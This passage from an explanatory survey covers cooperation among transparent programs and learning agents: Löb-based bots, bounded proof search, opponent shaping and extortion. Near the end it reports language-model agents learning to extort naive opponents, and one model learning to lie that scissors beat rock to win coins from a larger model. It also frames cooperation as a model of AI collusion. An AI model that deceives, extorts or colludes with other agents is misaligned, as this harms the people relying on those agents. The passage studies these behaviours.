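| 3 | □(*A* ∧ *B*) → (□*A* ∧ □*B*) | A proof that both cooperate yields a proof for each |
| 4 | □(*A* ∧ *B*) → (*A* ∧ *B*) | Steps 1 to 3 |
| 5 | *A* ∧ *B* | Löb's theorem applied to step 4 |

The derivation does not require the two programs to have the same text. They can be written in different programming languages and can even use somewhat different axioms.

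The proof of Löb's theorem explains why the argument seems to assume what it proves. Arithmetic can express sentences that refer to themselves, so there is a sentence Ψ equivalent to "if Peano arithmetic proves Ψ, then φ". The proof assumes that ⊢ (□φ → φ). The remaining steps use only basic facts about proofs. For example, if Peano arithmetic proves a sentence, it also proves that a proof of that sentence exists.

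| Step | Peano arithmetic proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → φ) | Choice of Ψ |
| 2 | □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □φ) | Step 1, applied inside a proof |
| 3 | □Ψ → □□Ψ | A proof can be checked by another proof |
| 4 | □Ψ → □φ | Steps 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □Ψ → φ | Step 4 and the assumption |
| 6 | Ψ | Steps 1 and 5 |
| 7 | □Ψ | Step 6 is a proof of Ψ |
| 8 | φ | Steps 5 and 7 |

The proof has eight steps and no regress. For the FairBots, φ is the sentence that both cooperate.

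### PrudentBot

FairBot earns 3 against CooperateBot, although it could earn 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw, because many things in the world behave like CooperateBot and nobody feels obliged to cooperate with them in return. Their deliberately silly example is a cold virus that could mutate and put its host in hospital but doesn't. The host has no obligation to help it infect friends in return.

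The improved program, PrudentBot, adds a second test. PA stands for Peano arithmetic, and PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent.

```
PrudentBot(opponent):
    if PA proves that opponent cooperates with PrudentBot
       and PA+1 proves that opponent defects against DefectBot: cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it and earns 5. FairBot and another PrudentBot pass both tests, so PrudentBot cooperates with them. PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason FairBot is.

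The check on how the opponent treats DefectBot is necessary. Suppose a program looks only for proofs about how its opponent treats it, and it cooperates with FairBot. FairBot then provably cooperates with it, as CooperateBot always does. The program has the same evidence in both cases, so it must cooperate with CooperateBot too.

PrudentBot needs the stronger system because the second test is about a proof search that fails. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof in PA that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so it would be inconsistent if it also proved that DefectBot cooperates. Conversely, an inconsistent system proves everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. FairBot therefore defects against DefectBot if and only if PA is consistent. PA can't prove its own consistency, but PA+1 takes it as an axiom. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests,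 it would defect even against its own copy.

One extra axiom isn't always enough for PrudentBot to cooperate with an unexploitable bot. The forum discussion *Is there only one FairBot?* describes a variant of FairBot that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves its opponent's cooperation. The variant is unexploitable and cooperates with its own copy, but PrudentBot defects against it. To pass PrudentBot's second test, the variant would need PA+1 to prove its own consistency, which it can't do.

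PrudentBot can use an even stronger system for the second test, which lets it cooperate with more programs at no extra risk. But Barasz and colleagues state that any program of this type that defects against DefectBot will fail to cooperate with some slower variants of FairBot. No program can be best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that rewards odd behaviour. Barasz and colleagues describe one that cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so PrudentBot does badly against it.

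### Proof searches with a limit

FairBot can't run as written, because its search through all possible proofs never ends if the one it needs doesn't exist. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a version called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which stops searching after trying every proof of up to *k* characters.

```
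DupocBot(k)(opponent):
    for each text of at most k characters:
        if the text proves that opponent cooperates with DupocBot(k):
            cooperate and stop
    defect
```

DupocBot defects even against CooperateBot if its proof-length limit is 10, because no proof of cooperation is that short. With a limit of a billion, it easily finds the proof and cooperates.

The original version of Löb's theorem doesn't cover limited searches. Critch proved one that does in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, which appeared in a logic journal in 2019. Let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof of at most *k* characters, and let *p*(*k*) be a claim that depends on *k*. If

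⊢ for every *k*, □ₖ*p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*),

then there is a threshold *K* such that

⊢ for every *k* > *K*, *p*(*k*).

The theorem still holds when the limit inside the box is smaller than *k*, as long as that limit grows fast enough, which in a typical proof system means faster than the logarithm of *k*.

For two copies of DupocBot, let *p*(*k*) be the claim that they cooperate. If this claim has a proof of at most *k* characters, both copies find it and cooperate, so the theorem's condition holds. The theorem then gives a single proof that *p*(*k*) is true for every *k* above *K*. Adapting that proof to a particular *k* adds about as many characters as it takes to write *k*, a number proportional to the logarithm of *k*. Once *k* is large enough, the adapted proof fits within *k* characters and both copies find it.

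Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty to predict this outcome, giving them around five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95% wrongly guessed that the search would run out and DupocBot would defect.

CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", reverses DupocBot's rule and defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. It never defects against a cooperator, which makes it seem friendlier than DupocBot, but two CupodBots with a high limit defect against each other because the self-fulfilling claim in their case is that both defect. Critch and colleagues suggest that the same could happen to human institutions. If two institutions cooperate only because neither knows enough to predict that the other will defect, disclosing how they work could end the cooperation.

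DupocBot can also cooperate with programs other than its own copies. Critch's theorem shows that any two programs will cooperate with each other if each one cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, as long as both limits are high and each program searches further when its opponent's code is longer. Another program, CIMCIC, looks for a proof that *if* it cooperates, its opponent will too. With a high limit, it cooperates with its own copy and with DupocBot.

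The argument also works for programs that act randomly. Suppose each program cooperates with probability *q* once it has proved that its opponent cooperates with at least that probability. They then both cooperate at the same time with probability at least 2*q* − 1, which is 80% when *q* is 0.9.

DupocBot defects even against a cooperative opponent if the opponent's code is so complicated that the shortest proof of its cooperation exceeds *k* characters. A principal who expects their program to meet DupocBot therefore has a reason to write code that is easy to analyse.

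### Swapping the two actions

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. They couldn't prove it, because a proof must show that both bots' proof searches fail, and Löb's theorem only shows that searches succeed. Duclaux and colleagues proved the conjecture in November 2026, for a proof system of their own design, by swapping the names of the two actions.

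Their system adds two symbols to Peano arithmetic, one for "cooperate" and one for "defect". The only axiom about them is that one stands for 0 and the other for 1, and it doesn't specify which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns DupocBot's code into CupodBot's. As a result, DupocBot finds a proof that CupodBot cooperates exactly when CupodBot finds a proof that DupocBot defects.

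If both searches succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. This can't happen, because DupocBot is unexploitable. Both searches must therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit. With the standard payoffs, DupocBot earns 5 and CupodBot earns 0.

Critch and colleagues considered a symmetry argument of this kind but saw a gap in it, because their swap of the two actions did not apply inside the program that checks proofs. Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by building a system in which the swap applies there too. The result doesn't automatically carry over to a system that treats the two actions differently, because a proof and its mirror image might then have different lengths.

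They also found an error in the 2022 paper. DIMCID, a program described there, defects if it proves that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. The paper says that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot, but with a high enough limit it defects against every program. In logic, "if I cooperate, you defect" counts as true whenever I defect. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore also prove the implication it is looking for, and finding that proof would make it defect. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists for any opponent. The mistake is easy to make because in ordinary speech "implies" suggests that one move causes the other.

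Errors like this are a good reason to have a computer check the proofs. Duclaux and colleagues used Lean, a programming language with a small core program that verifies every step. Their project has about 159,000 lines and took about two months. The researchers designed the definitions and theorems, while AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. Readers don't need to trust the agents, but they do need to check that the ten basic definitions describe the intended game. Another project, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, used Lean to check human-written proofs about nine programs.

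Most of the new code, about 96,000 lines, proves a theorem that replaces an assumption made by Critch and colleagues. They had assumed that a proof system can confirm any proof with a second proof whose length is proportional to that of the first. Duclaux and colleagues proved a much weaker bound for their system, in which the second proof's length can grow as the sixteenth power of the first's. The weaker bound is enough because the argument applies it only to proofs that are tiny compared with *k*.

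### Match-ups that remain undecided

Lean verifies proofs but doesn't guarantee that anyone can find them. Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs. The outcomes of the other nine depend on how long it takes to prove that a search fails.

A limited search for a proof can fail without there being a proof of that failure within the same limit. For example, a program might cooperate if it finds a proof, within *k* characters, that it will defect, and otherwise defect. It can't find such a proof, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be wrong. Its search therefore fails and it defects. If a proof of this failure fitted within *k* characters, it would also serve as a proof that the program defects, and the search would have found it. So no proof of the failure is that short.

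This matters when DupocBot plays against a program that cooperates only after its own search has failed. One such program, CupodTrollBot, searches for a proof that its opponent's text is identical to CupodBot's, defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. It finds none against DupocBot, so it cooperates. To cooperate too, DupocBot must first prove within *k* characters that CupodTrollBot's search of up to *k* characters fails.

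Such a proof would also show that the system has no contradiction of up to roughly *k* characters, since a contradiction would let CupodTrollBot prove anything. For any fixed length, the system can prove that it contains no contradiction that short, because there are only finitely many texts to check. Logicians have a lower bound on the length of this proof, but no one knows whether one of roughly *k* characters exists. If none does, DupocBot defects against CupodTrollBot and exploits it, but if DupocBot finds its proof, both cooperate.

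PrudentBot has the same problem. Duclaux and colleagues built a version that limits both tests to *k* characters. It defects against CooperateBot, as intended, but it is unknown whether it cooperates with DupocBot or even with its own copy. The original PrudentBot avoids the problem by using PA+1 for its second test. For limited searches, Duclaux and colleagues see no stronger system to use, only a higher limit. DupocBot is therefore the better-supported design for now, even though it doesn't exploit CooperateBot.

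### Eight programs in one population

A proof that two DupocBots cooperate leaves open why anyone would submit DupocBot. Duclaux and colleagues studied this question by letting principals choose among eight programs that can read their opponent's full code. They set the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs to 3, 2, 0 and −1 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Three of the programs, DBot, OBot and EBot, come from the 2013 LessWrong tournament.

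| Program | When it cooperates | Result against DupocBot |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always | Both cooperate |
| DefectBot | Never | Both defect |
| TitForTatBot | If the opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot | Both cooperate |
| OBot | If the opponent would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | Both defect |
| DBot | If the opponent would defect against DefectBot | Undecided |
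| EBot | If the opponent would defect against DefectBot but cooperate with CooperateBot or a program that mirrors it | Undecided |
| CupodBot | Unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects | DupocBot defects, CupodBot cooperates |
| DupocBot | If it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates | Both cooperate |

For the two undecided pairings, the main analysis assumes that DupocBot doesn't find its proof, so it defects while the other program cooperates.

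Principals may choose their programs at random, so there are infinitely many equilibria. Duclaux and colleagues list the 21 extreme ones, in three groups. Averaging these produces all the others.

| Extreme equilibria | Chance that both cooperate | Payoff to each principal |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 2 |
| 1 | 11/18, or about 61% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0% | 0 |

In the middle case, each principal submits CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third of the time and EBot a sixth of the time. Mutual defection is still possible in equilibrium, as it was for programs that compare texts.

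Every fully cooperative equilibrium uses only CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot, and each principal submits DupocBot at least one ninth of the time. The reason is that the other two programs are exploitable. Let *c* and *t* be the probabilities of CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. A rival who submits DefectBot earns 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against the other two, or 3*c* on average. This must not exceed the 2 points from cooperating, so *c* can be at most 2/3. A rival who submits OBot earns 2 against CooperateBot, 3 against TitForTatBot and 0 against DupocBot, so 2*c* + 3*t* can also be at most 2. Together, these conditions give

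*c* + *t* ≤ (2 + *c*)/3 ≤ 8/9,

which leaves at least 1/9 for DupocBot. No other program appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium. Two principals who always submit DupocBot are also in equilibrium.

Duclaux and colleagues ran the replicator equation from 1,000 random starting populations to see which equilibria they would reach. All 1,000 ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every run, with a final share between 15% and 100%, and coexisted with both CooperateBot and TitForTatBot in 955 of them. Once the exploiters are gone, all three programs earn 2 points in every encounter, so selection no longer favours one over another.

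The results change only a little with a different set of programs. Without CupodBot, every population still reached full cooperation. With two added "trolls", one that defects only against the exact text of DupocBot and one that does the same to CupodBot, 97.5% of populations reached it. The troll aimed at DupocBot cooperates with DefectBot, which gives DefectBot an advantage. When the researchers also added CIMCIC and a related program, all populations cooperated again, and CIMCIC survived alongside DupocBot. They also reran the original eight programs on the assumption that DupocBot finds its proofs in the two undecided pairings. Of 1,000 populations, 959 reached full cooperation, and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulation ended.

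But these sets overlap heavily, and all include DupocBot. The starting populations also favour cooperation, since DupocBot makes up an eighth of the original population on average at the start. A few DupocBots among many DefectBots would spread as slowly as programs that recognise only their own copies. The simulation also does not introduce new programs or penalise computing time. Critch and colleagues had proposed reducing a program's payoffs for the computation it spends on proof search. This would favour CooperateBot over DupocBot once the exploiters were gone, and so might let the exploiters return.

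Duclaux and colleagues treat mutual cooperation in this game as a model of collusion between AI systems. They also ran the experiment with programs that see only part of each other's identity.

### Whether such programs can run

DupocBot's search is far too slow to run as written. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 10¹⁰⁰ texts of 50 characters, and a useful proof would be far longer. In 2014, Barasz and colleagues answered "no, not yet" to the question of whether their results imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. They cited potentially intractable computations and the assumption that agents can exchange code reliably.

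It is also unclear how high the limit must be, since Critch's theorem shows that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists finding it among open problems for mathematicians and suggests starting with a weak proof system and two specific programs, then recording the smallest limit at which they cooperate.

Critch and colleagues reply that the programs don't have to try texts in alphabetical order. Their theorem holds for any order, so if both programs try the right proof first, they cooperate within a fraction of a second, because checking a proof is quick even when finding it is slow. But someone must find the proof beforehand, and it depends on the details of both programs. Principals who can agree on all of those details could almost as easily agree on a common text and submit CliqueBot. When the opponent isn't known in advance, Critch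 and colleagues propose using the search shortcuts in existing proof software. They conjecture that two DupocBots could then cooperate on an ordinary computer, but leave it to others to build them.

Duclaux and colleagues avoid the search altogether by proving from DupocBot's code what it would do, without running it. In the same way, one can show that a program always outputs an even number without waiting for the output. This fully answers the objection for theorists who want to know the outcome of a match, and it lets principals compare programs before submitting one. It doesn't help a deployed agent, which has to produce a move in time. However, the work shows that AI systems can write long formal proofs, so an agent might eventually find the proofs it needs by reasoning instead of exhaustive search. So far, the proofs concern programs a few lines long, and Duclaux and colleagues say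 that much work remains before the theory applies to large neural networks.

The main alternative to proof is simulation. Levine notes that its supporters consider it more robust and less "mind-bending" than arguments based on Löb's theorem. A program such as εGroundedFairBot is practical as long as each simulation takes little compute.

An agent could also act on a probability when it has no proof. Levine points to logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It treats each statement as a stock whose price is its probability, and sets prices so that no trader with limited computing power and bounded losses can make unlimited profits. An agent could use this method to estimate the probability that its opponent cooperates with it, and update the estimate while still looking for a proof. An agent that cooperates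 at 95% confidence doesn't have to wait for a proof, but unlike DupocBot, it will sometimes cooperate with an opponent that defects.

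## Learners that can see each other's parameters

The programs in the last two sections stay the same after their principals submit them. A principal can instead submit a learner, which adjusts its parameters after each game to earn more in the next. When two learners can see each other's parameters, each can respond to the other's latest version, which gives the other a reason to change again. They may settle on an equilibrium or keep changing forever.

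### Cycles and spirals

Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors take turns switching to a best response. If the first plays rock, the second switches to paper, then the first switches to scissors, the second to rock, and so on in a cycle. Whoever switched last is winning, so the other always has a reason to switch, and neither ever randomizes equally among the three moves.

Smaller adjustments don't solve the problem. A gradient learner changes its parameters by a small step in the direction that raises its payoff fastest. In matching pennies, let *x* be the amount by which the matching player's probability of heads exceeds 1/2, and let *y* be the same for its opponent. The matching player earns 4*xy* on average and the opponent earns −4*xy*. If both take a gradient step at the same time,

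*x* becomes *x* + *hy*, and *y* becomes *y* − *hx*,

where *h* is four times the learning rate. The equilibrium is at *x* = *y* = 0, and each step multiplies the squared distance from it by 1 + *h*². Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, use a game of this form to show that gradient learners can move away from an equilibrium at any learning rate. With *h* at 0.1, the players circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps and double their distance from it about every 140 steps, until a probability reaches 0 or 1.

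The frequencies of players' moves can converge even if the players keep changing moves. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player best-responds to the frequencies of the opponent's past moves instead of the latest move. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that these frequencies converge to minimax strategies in two-player zero-sum games with finitely many actions. In other games they may not converge. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley described a game with three actions per player in which the players stay with each combination of moves for longer and longer, so the frequencies never settle.

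Even if its average strategy converges, a player using fictitious play isn't protected from an opponent who can read it. Barring ties between best responses, the record of past moves determines the player's next move, so the opponent could win every round of rock-paper-scissors. To get the protection of the minimax theorem, a principal would have to submit the average strategy itself and draw each move from it at random.

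Learners that see each other's parameters can also predict the opponent's next step and compute their own gradient as if the opponent had already taken it. Letcher and colleagues call this LookAhead. In matching pennies, *x* becomes *x* + *h*(*y* − *hx*) and *y* becomes *y* − *h*(*x* + *hy*), and each step now multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1 − *h*² + *h*⁴. With *h* at 0.1, the distance halves about every 140 steps. Chongjie Zhang and Victor Lesser proved in 2010 that such learners reach a Nash equilibrium in games with two players and two actions each, if the learning rate is small enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, the only equilibrium they can reach is mutual defection.

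### Shaping the opponent's next step

A player's parameters also affect how its opponent will learn. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method that uses this influence, known as LOLA. Let *a* and *b* be the parameters of players 1 and 2, and let *V*₁ and *V*₂ be their average payoffs. A naive learner treats its opponent's parameters as fixed and raises *V*₁(*a*, *b*). A LOLA learner assumes that the opponent is about to take a naive step of its own, and raises

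*V*₁(*a*, *b* + η ∂*V*₂/∂*b*),

where η, the opponent learning rate, is the size of the step it expects. When η is small, this is approximately

*V*₁ + η (∂*V*₁/∂*b*)(∂*V*₂/∂*b*).

Both factors in the second part depend on *a*, so the derivative with respect to *a* has three terms.

| Term | Formula | Effect on player 1's update |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | ∂*V*₁/∂*a* | Raises its payoff if the opponent stays put |
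| Anticipating | η (∂²*V*₁/∂*a*∂*b*)(∂*V*₂/∂*b*) | Adjusts for where the opponent is heading |
| Shaping | η (∂*V*₁/∂*b*)(∂²*V*₂/∂*a*∂*b*) | Turns the opponent's next step in a direction that helps player 1 |

LookAhead uses the first term and the second, anticipating term. LOLA, as Foerster and colleagues introduced it, uses the first term and the third, shaping term. In a zero-sum game *V*₂ = −*V*₁, which makes the anticipating and shaping terms equal, so LOLA spirals inward in matching pennies just as LookAhead does.

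The two methods behave differently in bargaining. Hutter considers a proposer who has $10 and offers the responder either $5 or $2. The responder always accepts $5 and accepts $2 with probability *q*. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A naive responder keeps raising *q*, because $2 is better than nothing, and once *q* passes 5/8 the proposer earns more from the unfair offer. Suppose *q* is 1/2, the proposer makes the fair offer half the time, and both adjust these probabilities directly. With η at 0.1, the responder's naive term is 1, its anticipating term is −0.2 and its shaping term is −3.2. The total is −2.4, so a LOLA responder accepts fewer unfair offers, which pushes the proposer towards fairness.

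Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in infinitely repeated games. A policy consisted of five probabilities, one for the first move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. In a Prisoner's Dilemma that paid −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, two naive learners averaged −1.98 per round over 50 runs. Two LOLA learners averaged −1.06 and mostly learned to play tit for tat. In repeated matching pennies, LOLA learners settled on equal chances of heads and tails, while naive learners kept moving between nearly deterministic strategies.

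In a separate comparison, two naive learners earned −1.99 each. A LOLA learner earned −1.28 against a naive learner, which earned −1.54, and two LOLA learners earned −1.04 each. A principal therefore did better with LOLA whether the other principal chose LOLA or a naive learner. A more elaborate learner that expected its opponent to use LOLA gained nothing from that expectation. It earned −1.17 against an ordinary LOLA learner, which earned −1.14.

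Foerster and colleagues also tried removing the learners' access to each other's exact parameters, in a game where two neural networks collect coins. Taking any coin earns a point, but taking one of the opponent's colour makes the opponent lose two. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins LOLA learners took were their own colour when they could see each other's parameters, and about 60% when they had to estimate them from play. The estimates could never be exact, because many different settings of a network's parameters produce the same behaviour.

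### When both players try to shape

LOLA's assumption about its opponent is wrong when both players use LOLA. Each expects the other to take a naive step and give way, as *COLA* (2022) points out. Letcher and colleagues show the harm this can do with two riders who face opposite directions on a tandem bicycle. The riders pedal with forces *x* and *y* and earn

2*x* − (*x* + *y*)² and 2*y* − (*x* + *y*)².

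Each player wants to pedal forwards, but both lose if their forces don't roughly cancel. Naive learners stop when *x* + *y* = 1, where their payoffs add up to zero. A LOLA learner pedals harder because it expects the other to pedal less hard. If both players use LOLA with a learning rate of 0.1, they end up at *x* + *y* = 4/3 and lose an average of 4/9 each.

Letcher and colleagues' alternative, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), takes the LookAhead step plus *p* times the shaping term, where *p* is between 0 and 1. SOS recalculates *p* at every step, subject to two limits. If the shaping term points against the LookAhead step, *p* must be small enough that shaping cancels no more than a set fraction of that step, such as half. When the naive gradient is short, *p* can be no larger than the gradient's squared length, so shaping fades near points where both players' naive gradients are zero.

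SOS provably converges to a stable fixed point if it starts close enough to one and its learning rate is small enough. In the tandem game, SOS learners reached *x* + *y* = 1 and avoided LOLA's losses. They also played TIT FOR TAT in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma about as reliably as LOLA learners did, while LookAhead learners mostly defected.

Hutter then let the two methods play each other, and LOLA exploited SOS. This happens because, when *x* + *y* is a little above 1, an SOS rider eases off but a LOLA rider still pedals harder. The sum can stay in this range while the LOLA rider's force keeps rising and the SOS rider's keeps falling, which shifts payoff from the SOS rider to the LOLA rider for as long as they keep learning.

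The principals who choose the learning methods therefore face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both do better if both choose SOS than if both choose LOLA, but each does better with LOLA whatever the other chooses. A proof that a method converges safely when both learners use it isn't enough reason for a principal to use it against a rival.

### Learners that predict each other's moves

Most work on LOLA uses repeated games, in which a player can respond to the previous round. Hutter's main experiments use single games and let each player respond to a prediction of its opponent instead. A policy consists of four probabilities:

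- *p*, the probability of basing the move on a prediction of the opponent
- *u*, the probability of cooperating when it makes no prediction
- *r*, the probability of cooperating after predicting cooperation
- *s*, the probability of cooperating after predicting defection

If *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the two players' overall chances of cooperating, then

*c*₁ = (1 − *p*₁)*u*₁ + *p*₁(*r*₁*c*₂ + *s*₁(1 − *c*₂)),

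and *c*₂ has the same form. Hutter caps *p* at 0.999, so each player must answer independently at least once in a thousand games on average. This prevents an endless chain of predictions and gives the two equations a single solution. εGroundedFairBot, which copies its simulated opponent except for a small chance of cooperating outright, is one of the policies that the learners could find.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player received 30 for mutual cooperation and 10 for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector received 40 and the cooperator received 0. These large payoffs strengthen the effect of opponent-aware learning, in which a learner accounts for how its opponent will update. Multiplying every payoff by ten multiplies the naive term by ten but the anticipating and shaping terms by a hundred. Both learners started with all four probabilities near 1/2 and took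 1,000 gradient steps, and Hutter repeated this 100 times for each setting. The learners used all three terms and computed the objective exactly instead of with the small-η approximation.

Naive learners always ended up defecting, and so did LOLA learners whose η was far below their own learning rate of 1. With η at 1, the higher-scoring learner in each pair averaged a payoff of 29.2 and the other 28.7, close to the 30 that each would get from mutual cooperation. Cooperation was almost certain with η around 3. It became less common at higher values but remained the most likely outcome. SOS gave similar results. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Hutter found that only learners that ignored, or almost ignored, how their opponents learn failed to cooperate, though some later papers cite the study as evidence that transparent learners fail to cooperate.

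In pairs that cooperated, both learners reliably cooperated when they predicted cooperation, but their policies otherwise differed. One often moved without making a prediction and often cooperated even when it predicted defection. The other rarely moved without a prediction, but took advantage of its partner by sometimes defecting when it did. Payoffs also kept fluctuating after 200 steps, which suggests that the learners were still testing how far they could exploit each other.

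Naive learners couldn't sustain cooperation even when they started close to εGroundedFairBot, with *p*, *u* and *r* at about 95% and *s* at about 5%. They reached a high level of cooperation early on, but it began to decline after a few hundred steps. The equations show that two copies of the starting policy cooperate only 66% of the time, because each mistaken defection can set off others along the chain of predictions. The two copies earn 23.1 each, while a player that always cooperates earns 28.5 against the same policy. The naive gradient therefore favours predicting less often and cooperating regardless, which eventually leaves the opponent with little reason to cooperate. LOLA's shaping term opposes this drift, and pairs of LOLA learners kept cooperating for all 1,000 steps.

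In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Hutter compared η values of 1, 3, 10 and 30 and found that 3 was close to the best choice against every opponent, so a principal had little to gain by choosing a larger η to outwit a rival. Two LOLA learners with η at 3 earned 29.8 each, while two with η at 30 earned 23.9. Principals who choose η in their own interest would therefore end up with agents that cooperate.

### Chicken is harder

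In Hutter's version of Chicken, each player gets 30 if both swerve and −30 if both dare. If only one dares, that player gets 40 and the other gets 0. Two naive learners always settled on one daring and the other swerving. Small differences in their starting parameters decided which one dared, so each averaged 20. An opponent-aware learner can try to steer its rival into swerving. The table gives the average payoff of the LOLA learner in the row against the one in the column.

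| | Opponent's η = 1 | η = 3 | η = 10 | η = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Own η = 1** | 22.5 | 9.8 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
| **Own η = 3** | 33.0 | 21.2 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
| **Own η = 10** | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.9 | 9.8 |
| **Own η = 30** | 0.4 | 1.2 | 29.4 | 19.7 |

A learner with η at 3 earned 33.0 against one with η at 1, which earned 9.8. In the same match-up between SOS learners, the one with the larger η moved towards daring unconditionally, like a driver throwing out the steering wheel. But a larger η isn't always an advantage. A LOLA learner with η at 10 earned nothing against one with η at 1, perhaps because it projected its opponent's current direction too far ahead.

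3 was the best choice against every opponent, within statistical error. If both principals choose it, each averages 21.2, barely more than with naive learners. Seeing each other's parameters helped the players cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Chicken it mostly gave them a new way to compete over who yields.

The result was much worse when the learners used the small-η approximation with a large η. Both LOLA and SOS learners then often ended up daring, scoring −30 each. When both players dare, the naive gradient moves each towards swerving, but each learner predicted that its rival would swerve and so kept daring. SOS didn't prevent this because it limits shaping only relative to the LookAhead step, which was itself wrong.

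These experiments tested transparency under favourable conditions. The policies had only four parameters, and the learners could compute every gradient exactly and could reach a good cooperative policy. The results don't show that large neural networks would find such policies.

### Extortion of naive learners

LOLA looks one step ahead, but a player that expects to meet the same learner for a long time can plan over many of the learner's updates. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, this leads to extortion, a kind of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. One such extorter cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after only it cooperated, 7/26 after only its opponent cooperated, and 0 after mutual defection. With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both players earn 1 per round in the long run if the opponent always defects. If the opponent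 always cooperates, it earns 1.91 and the extorter earns 3.73. A naive learner gains by cooperating more, even though most of the benefit goes to the extorter.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found that agents trained to maximise their payoff over many of an opponent's updates learned to extort naive learners, even when the agents started out always defecting. When the researchers trained two such agents against each other, both became cooperative. Two copies of the extorter above would end up defecting forever and earning 1 point each, so each can gain by giving the other a better deal.

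Learning-aware agents needed naive learners among their training partners. Groups made up only of learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection, because none of them could watch an opponent learn and discover that its own behaviour affected what the opponent learned. This also explains why two LOLA learners earn little when each looks 20 steps ahead. The opponent each one simulates ends up so far from the real one that only the incentive to extort remains, so they try to extort each other.

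*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) found a case in which telling agents about their opponents destroyed cooperation. The researchers trained small neural networks that could adapt to an opponent during a 100-round game. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed policy with randomly chosen probabilities. Because the agents weren't told which kind of opponent they faced, they learned to infer this from the opponent's moves and respond. That made them open to extortion, and the pressure to extort one another eventually led to cooperation.

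The researchers then gave the agents the exact probabilities of each fixed policy and a marker that identified other learners. The agents no longer needed to work out what they were facing, and they ended up in mutual defection. This is consistent with Hutter's result, because the marker revealed that the opponent was a learner but none of its parameters, so an agent couldn't use it to predict the opponent's next update. The two studies suggest that information about an opponent helps learners cooperate if it reveals how their own behaviour will change that opponent, but can hinder cooperation if it only removes their need to adapt.

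### Opponent shaping with language models

A learner can shape its opponent without access to the opponent's parameters. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) used two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. One copy, the naive learner, updated its parameters after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, updated only after five games and received running counts of how often each combination of moves had occurred. The table shows average payoffs per round after training, in games whose payoff values differ from those used elsewhere.

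| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |

The opponent would have done better by always defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it could have broken even in matching pennies by choosing at random. Giving one agent a summary of past moves without the longer training horizon didn't produce this effect. Shaping can also benefit both sides. In the Stag Hunt, where two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but can each hunt a hare alone, shaping raised both players' average payoffs from 1.30 to 3.96. All of these games had two actions per player, and the experiments didn't include larger models.

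Language models can become exploitative without any shaping. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from several families against themselves with ordinary reinforcement learning, and all became greedy. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model against a frozen copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. The two models had to split ten coins, which were worth ten times as much to the player with the better hand in rock-paper-scissors. The small model learned to claim that scissors beat rock, and the larger one accepted this and gave up coins.

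LOLA is impractical for models of this size because its cost grows with the square of the number of parameters. Piche and colleagues instead used Advantage Alignment, a method that shapes opponents by changing how much each of the learner's own moves counts in training. A move's advantage is how much better it turned out than the player's average in that situation. If *A*₁(*t*) and *A*₂(*t*) are the two players' advantages at time *t*, player 1 trains on

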